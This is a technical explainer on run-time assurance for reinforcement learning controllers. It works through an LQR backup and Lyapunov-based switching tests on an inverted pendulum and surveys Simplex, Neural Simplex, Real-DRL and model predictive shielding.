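# Run-time assurance for reinforcement learning controllers: Lyapunov tests, LQR backups and what they guarantee

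## A learned controller, a model of the plant and a backup

Run-time assurance (RTA) lets an unverified controller operate a machine. A simpler controller, which engineers have analysed in advance, runs alongside it and takes over whenever the unverified controller's next command looks dangerous. The idea dates from the 1990s and has a new use in reinforcement learning, which produces controllers that often perform very well but have no formal guarantees.

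### Feedback, and what learning adds

A feedback controller repeatedly measures what a machine is doing, computes a correction and applies it. Control engineers call the machine the plant. Sensors measure its state, the few numbers that determine how it will move next, and actuators such as motors apply the correction. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois begin the history of feedback control with the centrifugal governor that James Watt patented in 1788, which kept steam engines at a roughly constant speed. Thermostats and cruise control work on the same principle. Feedback can hold up something that would otherwise fall over, but it can also cause instability, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, lists as a drawback.

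In classical control, an engineer uses a model of the plant to derive the rule that turns measurements into commands. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm finds this rule, called the policy, by trial and error. It tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Many of these algorithms need no equations for the plant, which is a large part of their appeal. But Kushwaha and Biron (2025) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that the resulting policy lacks the guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction that control theory can offer.

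An expected sum is an average over runs, so it can hide a rare but severe failure. In *Pendulum*, a standard benchmark from the Gymnasium library of simulated reinforcement learning problems, the reward at each step is the negative of the squared angle from upright, plus a tenth of the squared angular velocity, plus a thousandth of the squared torque. The worst possible step scores about −16.27, so a 200-step episode can't total less than about −3,255. Suppose policy A totals −1 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and −3,255 in the other, for an average of about −4.25. Policy B wobbles a little but never falls, and totals −5 every time. An algorithm that ranks policies by average reward ranks A higher. A heavier penalty for falling would reverse this ranking, but if A fell rarely enough, it would rank higher again, and a fall that happens once in a million runs may never occur in training.

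### Monitor, switch, backup

An RTA layer sits between the policy and the actuators and leaves the policy unchanged. It consists of a monitor, a switch and a backup controller. At each control step, the policy maps the measured state to a proposed action. The monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the state that this action would produce at the next update, then applies a safety test to the prediction. The switch sends the policy's action to the actuators unchanged if the prediction passes, and sends the backup controller's command instead if it fails. The cycle then repeats with a new measurement.

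*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), calls the policy's output the desired input and whatever reaches the actuators the actual input. In its formulation, the layer must keep the state within its constraints and, subject to that, keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one. In the tutorial's opening example, a human takes the policy's place. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted the impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

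RTA suits learned controllers because the safety argument involves only the monitor, the switch, the backup and the model. A team can retrain the policy, or make its neural network ten times larger, without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that RTA does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller, and that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. Because the guarantee depends on the model and the backup, it is worth building one of each in full.

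### The pendulum and its linear model

The example comes from *Learning When to Act*, in which Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) train policies in simulation under an RTA layer, using the physics of the Gymnasium pendulum. A rigid rod of mass m = 1 kg and length l = 1 m turns about one end, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque u of at most 2 N m in either direction. Gravity is g = 10 m/s². The angle from upright is θ, in radians, and the angular velocity is ω.

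Gravity acts at the middle of the rod, so it exerts a torque of (mgl/2) sin θ, which pulls the rod further from upright. The rod's moment of inertia about its end is ml²/3. Dividing total torque by moment of inertia gives the angular acceleration:

dω/dt = 15 sin θ + 3u

The sine makes this equation nonlinear, and most of the exact tools of control theory need a linear one. Close to upright, sin θ nearly equals θ, so the linearised model replaces one with the other. At θ = 0.15 rad (8.6°) the error is about 0.4 per cent. At 60°, where Haroon and colleagues end an episode as a failure, the linear model overstates the pull of gravity by about a fifth. With the state written as a column x = [θ; ω], where a semicolon starts a new row, the linear model is

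dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with A = [0 1; 15 0] and B = [0; 3]

The top row sets the angle's rate of change equal to ω, and the bottom row is the equation of motion. With the motor off, this model has a solution that grows as e^(3.87t), where 3.87 is the square root of 15. A small lean therefore grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, every 0.258 seconds, and any backup has to work faster than that.

### The LQR backup

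The backup is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a feedback rule of the form u = −Kx, where K is a fixed row of numbers. Stanford University's *Continuous time linear quadratic regulator* (2009) defines the LQR problem as choosing the input over time to minimise the integral of x'Qx + u'Ru, where a prime turns a column into a row, Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for using the actuator. Chen notes in *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control* that the designer specifies a performance index and no longer has to place the modes of the controlled system by hand.

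The LQR problem is also closely related to reinforcement learning. The University of Washington's *LQR* describes it as perhaps the simplest decision problem with continuous states and actions. A linear model and a quadratic cost make an exact solution possible.

Haroon and colleagues take Q = diag(10, 1) and R = 1, so the running cost is 10θ² + ω² + u². The solution passes through a symmetric matrix P that satisfies the algebraic Riccati equation,

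A'P + PA − PBR⁻¹B'P + Q = 0, with K = R⁻¹B'P

For two states this is small enough to solve by hand. Write P = [a b; b c]. The matrix equation then splits into three ordinary ones:

- 30b − 9b² + 10 = 0
- 2b − 9c² + 1 = 0
- a + 15c − 9bc = 0

The quadratic for b has roots 3.64 and −0.31. The negative root leads to a matrix P that is not positive definite, which means that x'Px would be negative for some states, and a cost cannot be negative. With b = 3.64, the other equations give c = 0.96 and a = 17.02. Hence

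P ≈ [17.02 3.64; 3.64 0.96] and K ≈ [10.92 2.88]

The backup therefore applies 10.92 N m against each radian of lean and 2.88 N m against each radian per second of rotation. Substituting u = −Kx into the linear model replaces A with A − BK. Both modes of A − BK decay, as e^(−3.38t) and e^(−5.25t), whereas one mode of A grows.

### Why V falls

Decaying modes already prove that the linear closed loop is stable. A Lyapunov function proves it in a form that a monitor can compute from a single measurement. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. For the pendulum the matrix P supplies one:

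V(x) = x'Px = 17.02θ² + 7.28θω + 0.96ω²

To see that it decreases, differentiate V along the closed loop. The result is x'[(A − BK)'P + P(A − BK)]x. The Riccati equation replaces A'P + PA with K'RK − Q, and the terms containing BK contribute −2K'RK, because PB equals K'R. What remains is

dV/dt = −x'(Q + K'RK)x = −(10θ² + ω² + u²)

So V falls at exactly the rate at which cost accumulates. Integrating from now until the pendulum comes to rest shows that V(x) is the total future cost of starting at x under the LQR. *Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* (2019) interprets V in the general case as a generalised energy, and its rate of loss as the associated dissipation.

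Haroon and colleagues also calculate that V falls at a rate of at least 6.23 times its current value per second, whatever the state, so 0.05 seconds of continuous feedback removes at least 27 per cent of it. The states with V below a chosen constant form an ellipse in the plane of θ and ω. Because V never rises under this feedback, the linear model cannot leave the ellipse once inside it.

### Where the motor runs out

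The formula u = −Kx does not include the motor's limit. A real controller clips the command to the range from −2 to 2 N m, which is called saturation. When the command saturates, the closed loop is no longer A − BK, so the calculation above does not apply.

For a pendulum at rest, the backup saturates at 2/10.92 = 0.183 rad, or 10.5°. Haroon and colleagues set their safety limit lower, at 0.15 rad, to leave the backup some torque in reserve. But an angle limit alone does not keep the backup in the range where its analysis holds, because the commanded torque also depends on angular velocity. At θ = 0, an angular velocity of 0.70 rad/s saturates the command. Their simulated episodes start with an angle of up to 0.1 rad and an angular velocity of up to 0.5 rad/s. When both are at their maximum and in the same direction, the LQR command is 2.53 N m, which exceeds the 2 N m limit.

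The backup can still recover the pendulum after the motor saturates. Full torque produces an angular acceleration of 6 rad/s², which gravity matches at sin θ = 0.4, or 23.6°. Beyond that angle, a pendulum at rest keeps falling whatever the motor does. Between 10.5° and 23.6°, the backup still works from rest, but we can no longer use the quadratic formula to explain why.

### Holding the input between updates

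Continuous feedback is an idealisation too. A digital controller reads the state, computes a torque, and has the motor apply it until the next update. This is called a zero-order hold. In the work of Haroon and colleagues, the shortest interval between updates is 0.05 seconds, and the backup always uses it. During the hold, the torque depends on the pendulum's state at the last measurement, so showing that V still falls requires a new proof.

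Let τ be the length of the hold. With u constant, the linear model has the exact solution

x(τ) = e^(Aτ) x(0) + Γu, where Γ is the integral of e^(As)B over s from 0 to τ

The matrix exponential e^(Aτ) describes the motion with the motor off, and Γ is the displacement that one newton-metre adds. With k = √15, the exponential is [cosh kτ, sinh(kτ)/k; k sinh kτ, cosh kτ]. At τ = 0.05 it comes to [1.0188 0.0503; 0.7547 1.0188], and Γ comes to [0.00376; 0.15094]. Putting u = −Kx(0) into the solution collapses everything into a single matrix that carries the state from one update to the next:

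M = e^(Aτ) − ΓK ≈ [0.978 0.039; −0.893 0.585]

After one update V equals x'M'PMx. It has not risen from any starting state exactly when x'(P − M'PM)x is at least zero for every x. A symmetric matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite, and the test for it is that no eigenvalue is negative (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose line it leaves unchanged). Here

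P − M'PM ≈ [6.34 1.53; 1.53 0.44]

with eigenvalues of about 6.71 and 0.063. The smaller one agrees with the value that Haroon and colleagues report. It looks uncomfortably close to zero, but its size depends on the units of the state, and the relative fall is more informative: in the linear model each unsaturated backup step removes between 28 and 49 per cent of V. At 0.05 seconds, holding the input costs the backup essentially nothing.

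Longer holds give different results. The table repeats the calculation for them with the same K and P. The middle column gives the eigenvalue of M with the largest magnitude. If it lies between −1 and 1, deviations die out over successive updates.

| Hold (s) | Largest eigenvalue of M | Smallest eigenvalue of P − M'PM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.104 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.134 |
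| 0.25 | −1.01 | −0.017 |
| 0.397 | −3.44 | −153 |

Both tests fail when the interval between updates reaches about 0.249 seconds. If the pendulum starts exactly upright and rotating at some small speed, the LQR commands a torque against the rotation, in proportion to that speed, and holds it until the next update. The rod stops after about 0.125 seconds, but the torque is still on and drives it back the way it came. At 0.249 seconds the rod passes through upright at its original speed in the opposite direction. If the next update comes at that instant, the cycle repeats in mirror image for ever. If it comes any later, the rod is moving faster than when it started, and each correction makes the next error larger until the pendulum falls over.

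Haroon and colleagues tested this case by holding the LQR input for a fixed 0.397 seconds, the average interval that their learned policy achieves, and the pendulum fell. They attribute the failure to the hold being longer than 0.258 seconds, the time in which a lean grows by a factor of e. That comparison correctly predicts the fall here, but the more exact cause is that the gain K was computed for continuous feedback and is too aggressive for a command held for 0.397 seconds. A gain computed for that interval would stabilise the linear model, at least if the motor had no torque limit, and Haroon and colleagues mention such a redesign as a remedy for a larger plant. The sampled condition therefore certifies a gain and a hold together, and changing either one means checking the condition again.

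### One step, with numbers

Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.14 rad and is tipping outward at 0.15 rad/s, so that V is 0.508. The policy proposes a torque of +1 N m for the next 0.05 seconds, which would push the pendulum further out. The linear model predicts an angle of 0.154 rad, which exceeds the limit of 0.15, so the switch selects the backup. The backup's command is −(10.92 × 0.14 + 2.88 × 0.15), or −1.96 N m, which is just within the motor's range. Multiplying the state by M gives an angle of 0.143 rad and an angular velocity of −0.037 rad/s. The pendulum leans slightly more than before, but it is now moving back towards upright, and V has fallen by 39 per cent to 0.310. The policy's action would have doubled V to 1.02.

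If the policy instead proposes −0.5 N m from the same state, the push is in the right direction but weak. The predicted angle is 0.148 rad, which passes the test, so the monitor accepts the action and V rises to 0.604. The rule allows this because the decrease condition applies to the backup's commands and the monitor tests only the angle. In the new state, the rod is moving outward at 0.183 rad/s and the LQR would command 2.15 N m, more than the motor can give. The pendulum is in no real danger, because full torque there is still more than twice the torque from gravity. But the proof that certified the backup assumed an unsaturated command, so one permitted action has taken the plant to a state the proof doesn't cover. Preventing this requires a test on angle and velocity together, such as a limit on V.

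## The Simplex architecture: switching while the backup can still recover

In the Simplex architecture, the unverified controller may take any action that leaves the system in a state from which the backup can recover. On the pendulum, a limit on V can enforce this condition.

### Upgrading software on a running plant

Simplex began as a way to install new control software without stopping the plant, even if the software contained errors. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) attributes the safety of such upgrades to "analytically redundant" controllers, which work differently but can each keep the same plant under control.

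Sha gave the idea its general form in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001), which questions the common belief that diverse software is robust. Foo writes in a summary, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, that a simple and reliable core that can perform the critical functions matters more than the degree of diversity. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

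In the Simplex architecture, a decision module chooses between an unverified advanced controller and a trusted baseline controller. On the pendulum, the advanced controller is the learned policy, the baseline controller is the LQR backup, and the decision module is the monitor and switch.

### Recoverable states

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) defines an action as unrecoverable if it would take the plant, within one time step, to a state from which the backup can no longer guarantee safety. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can guarantee safety. This region contains no unsafe states, and the plant never leaves it while the backup is in control.

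Phan and colleagues give the example of a wheeled rover whose backup brakes at 1.6 m/s². At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. They also require a clearance of 0.2 m and allow 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors, so at top speed the rover is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At lower speeds it can safely go closer.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but it can't stop in time. Similarly, a pendulum can be within its angle limit but moving too fast for the backup controller to recover it.

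The exact recoverable region is often hard to compute, so a designer can instead use a smaller region with a known formula, commonly a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function.

### The proof by induction

Let E be the ellipse of states where V is at most some constant c. Suppose that the LQR command stays within the motor's range everywhere in E, and that an unsaturated backup step never raises V. The eigenvalues of P − M'PM establish the second condition for a hold of 0.05 seconds. At each update, the monitor predicts the next state under the policy's action and accepts the action only if that state is in E.

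The claim is that a pendulum that starts in E is in E at every later update. Suppose that it is in E at some update. There are two cases:

- The predicted state lies in E, and the switch applies the policy's action. If the model is exact, the pendulum arrives at the predicted state, which is in E.
- The predicted state lies outside E, and the switch applies the LQR command. The pendulum is in E now, so the command does not saturate and V does not rise. V therefore remains at most c, and the next state is in E.

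In both cases the pendulum is in E at the next update, and the same reasoning then applies to the update after that. The conclusion would hold even if the policy's actions were random.

The proof covers only the moments when the controller updates. Between two updates, the rod could slightly exceed an angle limit and come back. With 2 N m of torque and a hold of 0.05 seconds, this overshoot is less than 0.002 rad.

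### Two ellipses for the pendulum

The LQR command stays within 2 N m on the ellipse V ≤ c if c is at most 0.463. Since K = B'P, the largest command on the ellipse is the square root of c(B'PB), where B'PB is 9 × 0.959, or 8.63. Setting this command to 2 N m gives c = 4/8.63, or 0.463.

This ellipse contains angles of up to 0.38 rad, beyond the limit of 0.15 rad. The largest angle on an ellipse is √(0.311c), where 0.311 is the top-left entry of P⁻¹. Keeping the angle within 0.15 rad therefore requires c to be at most 0.0225/0.311, or 0.072.

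| | V ≤ 0.463 | V ≤ 0.072 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest angle (rad) | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Largest angle at rest (rad) | 0.165 | 0.065 |
| Largest angular velocity when upright (rad/s) | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Largest backup torque (N m) | 2.00 | 0.79 |

The smaller ellipse enforces the angle limit, but it excludes many harmless states. For example, a pendulum at rest at 0.1 rad has V = 0.170, more than twice the limit that defines the ellipse, even though its angle only decreases under the LQR. This happens because the ellipse is tilted in the plane of θ and ω, so it includes a pendulum at 0.15 rad that is returning at 0.57 rad/s but excludes one at rest beyond 0.065 rad.

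The smaller ellipse covers about half the area of starting states that Haroon and colleagues use, and the larger one covers about 95 per cent. If the system starts outside the smaller ellipse, the backup can control it first. From rest at 0.1 rad, the backup reduces V to 0.107 after one update and 0.069 after two, so the policy can take over after a tenth of a second.

The smaller ellipse also restricts the policy once it is in control. From rest at 0.05 rad, the policy may apply full torque towards upright but at most 0.16 N m outward. An outward push of 1 N m would pass an angle test, since the angle would be only 0.055 rad at the next update, but the Simplex test rejects it because it would raise V to 0.160. Simulating the backup for several steps can give a more permissive test, but it requires more computation.

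### What the proof assumes

Besides the properties of the backup, the induction assumes that the plant starts in E, the measured state is the true state, commands take effect without delay, and the model is exact.

Measurement errors matter most near the edge of the ellipse. Suppose the sensors show the pendulum at rest at 0.06 rad, where V is 0.061. If it is actually tipping outward at 0.05 rad/s, V is 0.086 and the pendulum is outside the smaller ellipse. Delay has a similar effect because V can grow by up to 48 per cent in 0.05 seconds with the motor off. A backup that starts one update late may therefore start from a state that the proof does not cover.

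If the model is inexact, the backup case of the proof has room for error, because a backup step in the smaller ellipse reduces V by at least 28 per cent. The case where the policy acts has no such margin. The monitor accepts a predicted state exactly on the boundary, and any outward error then takes the plant across it.

The remedy is a stricter test. An unmodelled torque d, such as friction, moves the next state by Γd and adds at most 0.162|d| to √V. From anywhere in the smaller ellipse, a backup step reduces √V by enough to absorb a d of about 0.25 N m. To give the policy's actions the same margin, the monitor must accept only predicted states with V up to 0.052 instead of 0.072. This margin easily covers the difference between sin θ and θ, which amounts to a torque of about 0.003 N m at 0.15 rad.

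A margin works only while the error stays within the bound the designer chose. Simplex protects against software faults more readily than against physical failures. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change the plant's dynamics, so the original Simplex design may not work on the damaged system.

### Handing control back: the Neural Simplex Architecture

In the original architecture, once the advanced controller produced an unrecoverable action, the decision module disabled it until someone re-enabled it by hand. This makes sense for a faulty software upgrade, but a learned policy may perform well almost everywhere and fail in a few states.

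The induction proof still holds if the policy resumes control at any update where its action passes the test, but control may then alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. They either simulate the policy for several steps and return control to it if it would not trigger the backup, or wait until the plant is well inside the recoverable region. Their rover uses the second method, returning control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, compared with the 0.41 m that triggers the backup at top speed.

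Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the backup controls the plant. At each step, the policy still proposes an action, which a simulator applies to a copy of the plant. The learning algorithm penalises the action if it is unrecoverable and otherwise rewards it for performance.

In the rover experiment, Phan and colleagues first trained a policy for 5 million steps to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. They then ran it under Neural Simplex from 10,000 random starting states. The backup intervened in 456 of these runs and drove for 70,974 steps, and each step gave one retraining update. They tested the policy without its backup from 1,000 starting states, before and after retraining. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped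 less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover met.

Their other main experiment controls an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup can only turn off the pump, since no action can remove insulin already delivered. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the initial policy, and it took the simulated patient to an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none, and its average return rose from 824 to 2,402.

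The eight remaining failures on the rover show why the backup is still needed. Retraining makes it intervene less often, but the guarantee still comes from the decision module.

Phan and colleagues compared two ways of treating unrecoverable actions during initial training on an inverted pendulum. One replaced each such action with the backup's action and trained the policy on the replacement. The other penalised the policy's own action and ended the run safely. They trained policies for a million steps with each method, using two standard learning algorithms, and then tested them from 1,000 starting states. Every test run of the policies trained on replacements contained an unrecoverable action, while no run of the penalised policies did. When the backup's action replaces the policy's own in the training data, the policy doesn't learn that its own action was a mistake. The difference in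 returns between the methods is harder to interpret, because the test ended each run at the first unrecoverable action, whereas with a backup in place the run would have continued.

### Learning on the real machine, with a teacher

More recent systems use the backup as a teacher. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao, Sha and colleagues, 2024) starts with a policy trained in simulation, called the student, and lets it continue learning on the real plant to close the gap between simulator and reality without endangering the plant. The student's action is the sum of a neural network's output and a fixed linear feedback term. The teacher is a controller derived from a physical model.

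The safe set is again an ellipsoid, s'Ps ≤ 1, where s is the state, and it lies inside the designer's limits for the plant. When s'Ps reaches a threshold ε below 1, the teacher takes over for a fixed number of steps. It steers the plant towards a point between the current state and the target, using a gain computed from a model of the plant at the current state. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the model's error changes only gradually with the state, the distance to this point shrinks by a fixed factor at each step and the plant stays in the ellipsoid.

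The trigger is weaker than the test in the induction proof because it checks only the current state, not the result of the student's next action. The gap between ε and 1 therefore has to cover the largest increase in V that the student can cause in one step. On the pendulum with the smaller ellipse, no threshold would be low enough, because full torque for 0.05 seconds takes a pendulum from rest at upright, where V is zero, to V = 0.105, which is outside that ellipse. A faster update rate or a larger safe set would help, but the designer has to check that the gap is large enough separately from the theorem about the teacher.

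Cao and colleagues tested the system on a simulated cart-pole, a pendulum hinged to a moving cart, with friction outside the range used in pre-training. In the trials they report, the cart-pole stayed in its ellipsoid after two episodes of further learning. It left the ellipsoid under the pre-trained policy and under a policy that continued to learn without a teacher. They also tested the system on a real four-legged robot, with ε = 0.65 and ten steps of teacher control after each trigger. The student had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, but the real robot was commanded to walk at 0.35 m/s. The robot stayed within its safety limits from the first episode. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, it could walk safely with the teacher switched off.

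These students learn from the teacher's actions, which replace their own in the training data. A similar method failed in every test run on the pendulum of Phan and colleagues. The outcome may differ here because Cao and colleagues reward the student for reducing s'Ps, which gives it information about safety even when the teacher has chosen the action. Their student also starts from a pre-trained policy with a stabilising linear term. The experiments do not separate these factors.

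Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, extend the design to students that learn from scratch. The student keeps the teacher's experience and its own in separate stores and draws more of its training samples from the teacher's as the plant approaches its safety limits. When the teacher takes over, it computes a new gain from a linear model for the state at that moment. Let W be the weighted squared distance to the teacher's goal. The proof shows that

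W(next) < αW + (1 + 1/φ)κ

where α is between 0 and 1, φ is a positive design parameter, and κ bounds the weighted squared error of the model. W shrinks until the model error balances the decay, at no more than (1 + 1/φ)κ/(1 − α). If κ is small enough, the plant stays safe and returns to the region where the student may drive. This is the pendulum's margin against an unmodelled torque in a more general form.

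Mao and colleagues' theorem requires the unknown error to stay below κ, although they claim assured safety in the face of "unknown unknowns". They acknowledge that severe conditions may violate this assumption, and for such cases they add a correction that estimates the model error from the previous step and adjusts the teacher's action to cancel it. The correction assumes that the error changes little between steps, which could be false during a sudden impact. In demonstrations, their real robot withstood kicks, side pushes and a falling payload of about 4 pounds, but a few demonstrations cannot establish a bound on what it will withstand.

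In simulation, Mao and colleagues compared several designs on a four-legged robot crossing uneven, icy ground. With a conventional runtime assurance system, the robot fell after two of the four waypoints. With a Neural Simplex system, it hit an obstacle after two. The teacher alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds using 26,818 joules. Real-DRL took 45.3 seconds and used 21,742 joules, about 19 per cent less energy than the teacher. Mao and colleagues report only one outcome for each design, so failure rates can't be estimated from these results.

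Computing a new gain during operation also takes time. Mao and colleagues measured 49 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a standard Python solver and 14 milliseconds with their own solver in C. The pendulum's controller updates every 50 milliseconds, so a gain from the Python solver would arrive almost a full update late, whereas the fixed LQR gain is available immediately.

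## Model predictive shielding on a cart-pole

A one-step test can't be more permissive than the set it checks against, so the pendulum's smaller ellipse, V ≤ 0.072, rules out many pushes that the backup could easily undo. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for Simplex designs in general, where checking a fixed Lyapunov ellipsoid takes little computation but is conservative for nonlinear systems.

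Bastani's model predictive shielding (MPS) keeps the small verified set but lets the plant leave it. The monitor simulates the proposed action followed by several steps of the backup controller, and accepts the action if the simulated run stays safe and ends in the verified set.

Take the strongest outward push on the pendulum, 2 N m for 0.05 seconds from rest at 0.05 rad, followed by the LQR backup:

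| | Angle (rad) | Angular velocity (rad/s) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the push | 0.058 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| After 1 backup step | 0.071 | 0.146 | 0.180 |
| After 2 backup steps | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.108 |
| After 3 backup steps | 0.074 | −0.054 | 0.067 |

The one-step test rejects this push because V jumps to 0.313, but a test that simulates three backup steps accepts it. The angle peaks at half the limit of 0.15 rad, the backup uses at most 1.62 N m, and the pendulum is back in the ellipse after 0.15 seconds.

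### Verifying the LQR around an unstable equilibrium

Bastani demonstrated MPS on a cart-pole. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the action is the cart's acceleration. The pole must stay within 0.15 rad of upright, the same limit as on the pendulum. A stationary cart with an upright pole is in equilibrium anywhere on the track, but the equilibrium is unstable because any lean grows unless the cart moves to correct it.

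As on the pendulum, the designer linearises the dynamics around one equilibrium, computes the LQR and takes V = x'Px. V decreases everywhere in the linear model, but in the nonlinear model it may decrease only near the equilibrium. The designer therefore looks for the largest ε such that every state with V ≤ ε is safe and V does not increase from any of these states.

There are infinitely many such states, so testing samples of them proves nothing. Let f(x) be the state one step after x under the LQR. An optimiser searches for a function λ(x), never negative, such that for every x

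V(x) − V(f(x)) + λ(x)(V(x) − ε) ≥ 0

Where V is at most ε, the term with λ is zero or negative, so the inequality can hold only if V does not rise. Where V exceeds ε, the term is positive, so the inequality can hold even if V rises. A second inequality of this form keeps the set inside the safety limits.

Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is still intractable in general. But a sum of squares is never negative, and semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, can efficiently search for a way to write a polynomial as one. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². The method therefore requires the left side of each inequality to be a sum of squares. On the linear pendulum, this is the earlier eigenvalue test. V(x) − V(Mx) equals x'(P − M'PM)x, which is a sum of two squares with λ = 0 because both eigenvalues of P − M'PM are positive. Some polynomials that are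 never negative are not sums of squares, so the search may return a smaller set than necessary, but any set it returns satisfies the conditions.

The dynamics must be polynomial too, so Bastani replaces them with a fifth-degree Taylor approximation. Strictly, the certificate then applies to the approximation and not to the cart-pole, although the fifth-degree approximation of sine is off by only about two parts in a billion at 0.15 rad.

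Since a cart-pole behaves the same way everywhere on the track, the designer can compute one gain and one region and shift them to any cart position. The verified set is the union of the shifted regions. The proof that the LQR keeps the plant in this union seems to have a small gap. At each step the LQR steers toward the equilibrium at the cart's current position, and the proof assumes that a state in any of the regions also lies in the region around that equilibrium. The regions are tilted ellipsoids, so this need not be true. Choosing an equilibrium whose region contains the state, and keeping it as the target for the rest of the recovery, would close the gap.

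Other controllers that hand over to an LQR also need a verified region. In *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), one controller swings the pole up from hanging and an LQR then balances it upright. The handover is valid only if every state that triggers it lies in the LQR's certified region. The bounds on the swing-up are too loose to prove this, so the designer has to ensure it when setting the thresholds. MPS checks the corresponding condition at run time for each proposed action.

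### The recovery policy and the test

To let the cart travel, Bastani trains a second neural network, the recovery policy, which steers the plant back to the verified set. The complete backup uses this network outside the set and the LQR inside it. Each control step then runs as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, and the model predicts the next state.
2. From that state, the monitor simulates up to N steps of the recovery policy.
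3. If the simulated run reaches the verified set without breaking a safety limit, the switch applies the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the switch applies the backup's action.

A plant that starts in the verified set always has a safe plan available. The proof is the Simplex induction, with the recoverable states in place of the ellipse. The plan is to use the LQR while the plant is inside the set and, when it is outside, to follow the rest of the path from the last successful simulation.

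Only the LQR has a proof that covers a whole region of states and all future time. Bastani proves nothing about either neural network. The simulation checks a single trajectory, which is enough because, with an exact deterministic model, the plant will follow that trajectory if the backup takes over. A badly trained recovery policy therefore makes the shield intervene more often but does not make the plant unsafe. However, the model has to be accurate over the whole recovery, whereas the one-step test relies on a single prediction.

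### The cart-pole experiments

In Bastani's task, the cart had to move right at a target velocity of 0.1, and the pole could not lean more than 0.15 rad. Bastani trained both networks, each with one hidden layer of 200 units, by gradient descent through the known dynamics. Training runs lasted 200 steps, and each state variable started between −0.05 and 0.05. The shield simulated up to 100 recovery steps. Bastani compared it with the learned policy alone and with a shield without a recovery policy (N = 0), using 100 random runs to estimate the distance travelled and the proportion of visited states that were safe.

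All three controllers stayed safe over 200 steps. The unshielded policy travelled furthest, followed by the full shield and then the shield with N = 0, which could not leave the verified set. Shielding prevented no failures here and reduced the distance travelled, although only the shielded controllers had a guarantee. Comparing the two shields is more informative because they use the same LQR and verified set and differ only in the length of the test's lookahead.

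Bastani then ran the same networks for 1,000 steps, longer than in training. Both shielded controllers remained perfectly safe, but the safety score of the unshielded policy, which had looked perfect before, fell to essentially zero. The score is defined as the proportion of visited states that are safe, yet by that definition a policy that is safe for its first 200 steps should score at least 20 per cent over 1,000. The result makes more sense if the score is the proportion of runs that stayed safe throughout.

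### Bounding every state the backup can reach

Simulating a single trajectory is not a sufficient check if the model omits a disturbance. When the pendulum's push is repeated with an unmodelled outward torque of 0.1 N m acting throughout, V is 0.090 after three backup steps instead of the predicted 0.067, so the pendulum is still outside the ellipse when it was predicted to be inside. One more step reduces V to 0.064, so the error does no harm here, but nothing in the simulation indicated it.

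*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single trajectory with a bound on every trajectory that the disturbances could produce. The spacecraft's state has five variables, two for orientation and three for rotation. At each update, the filter computes a series of five-dimensional boxes that are certain to contain the state, first under the requested command and then under the backup. It accepts the command if no box contains an unsafe state and the last box lies entirely inside a verified set.

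The boxes are computed with mixed monotonicity. The upper edge of each variable moves at the fastest rate of increase that any disturbance, and any values of the other variables in the box, could produce. The lower edge moves at the slowest rate. The ten edges obey one differential equation, so a single simulation gives bounds for all disturbances. Boxes usually contain many states that the spacecraft cannot reach, which makes the test stricter than necessary. Abate and colleagues obtain much smaller boxes by describing the rotation with angular momentum instead of angular velocity.

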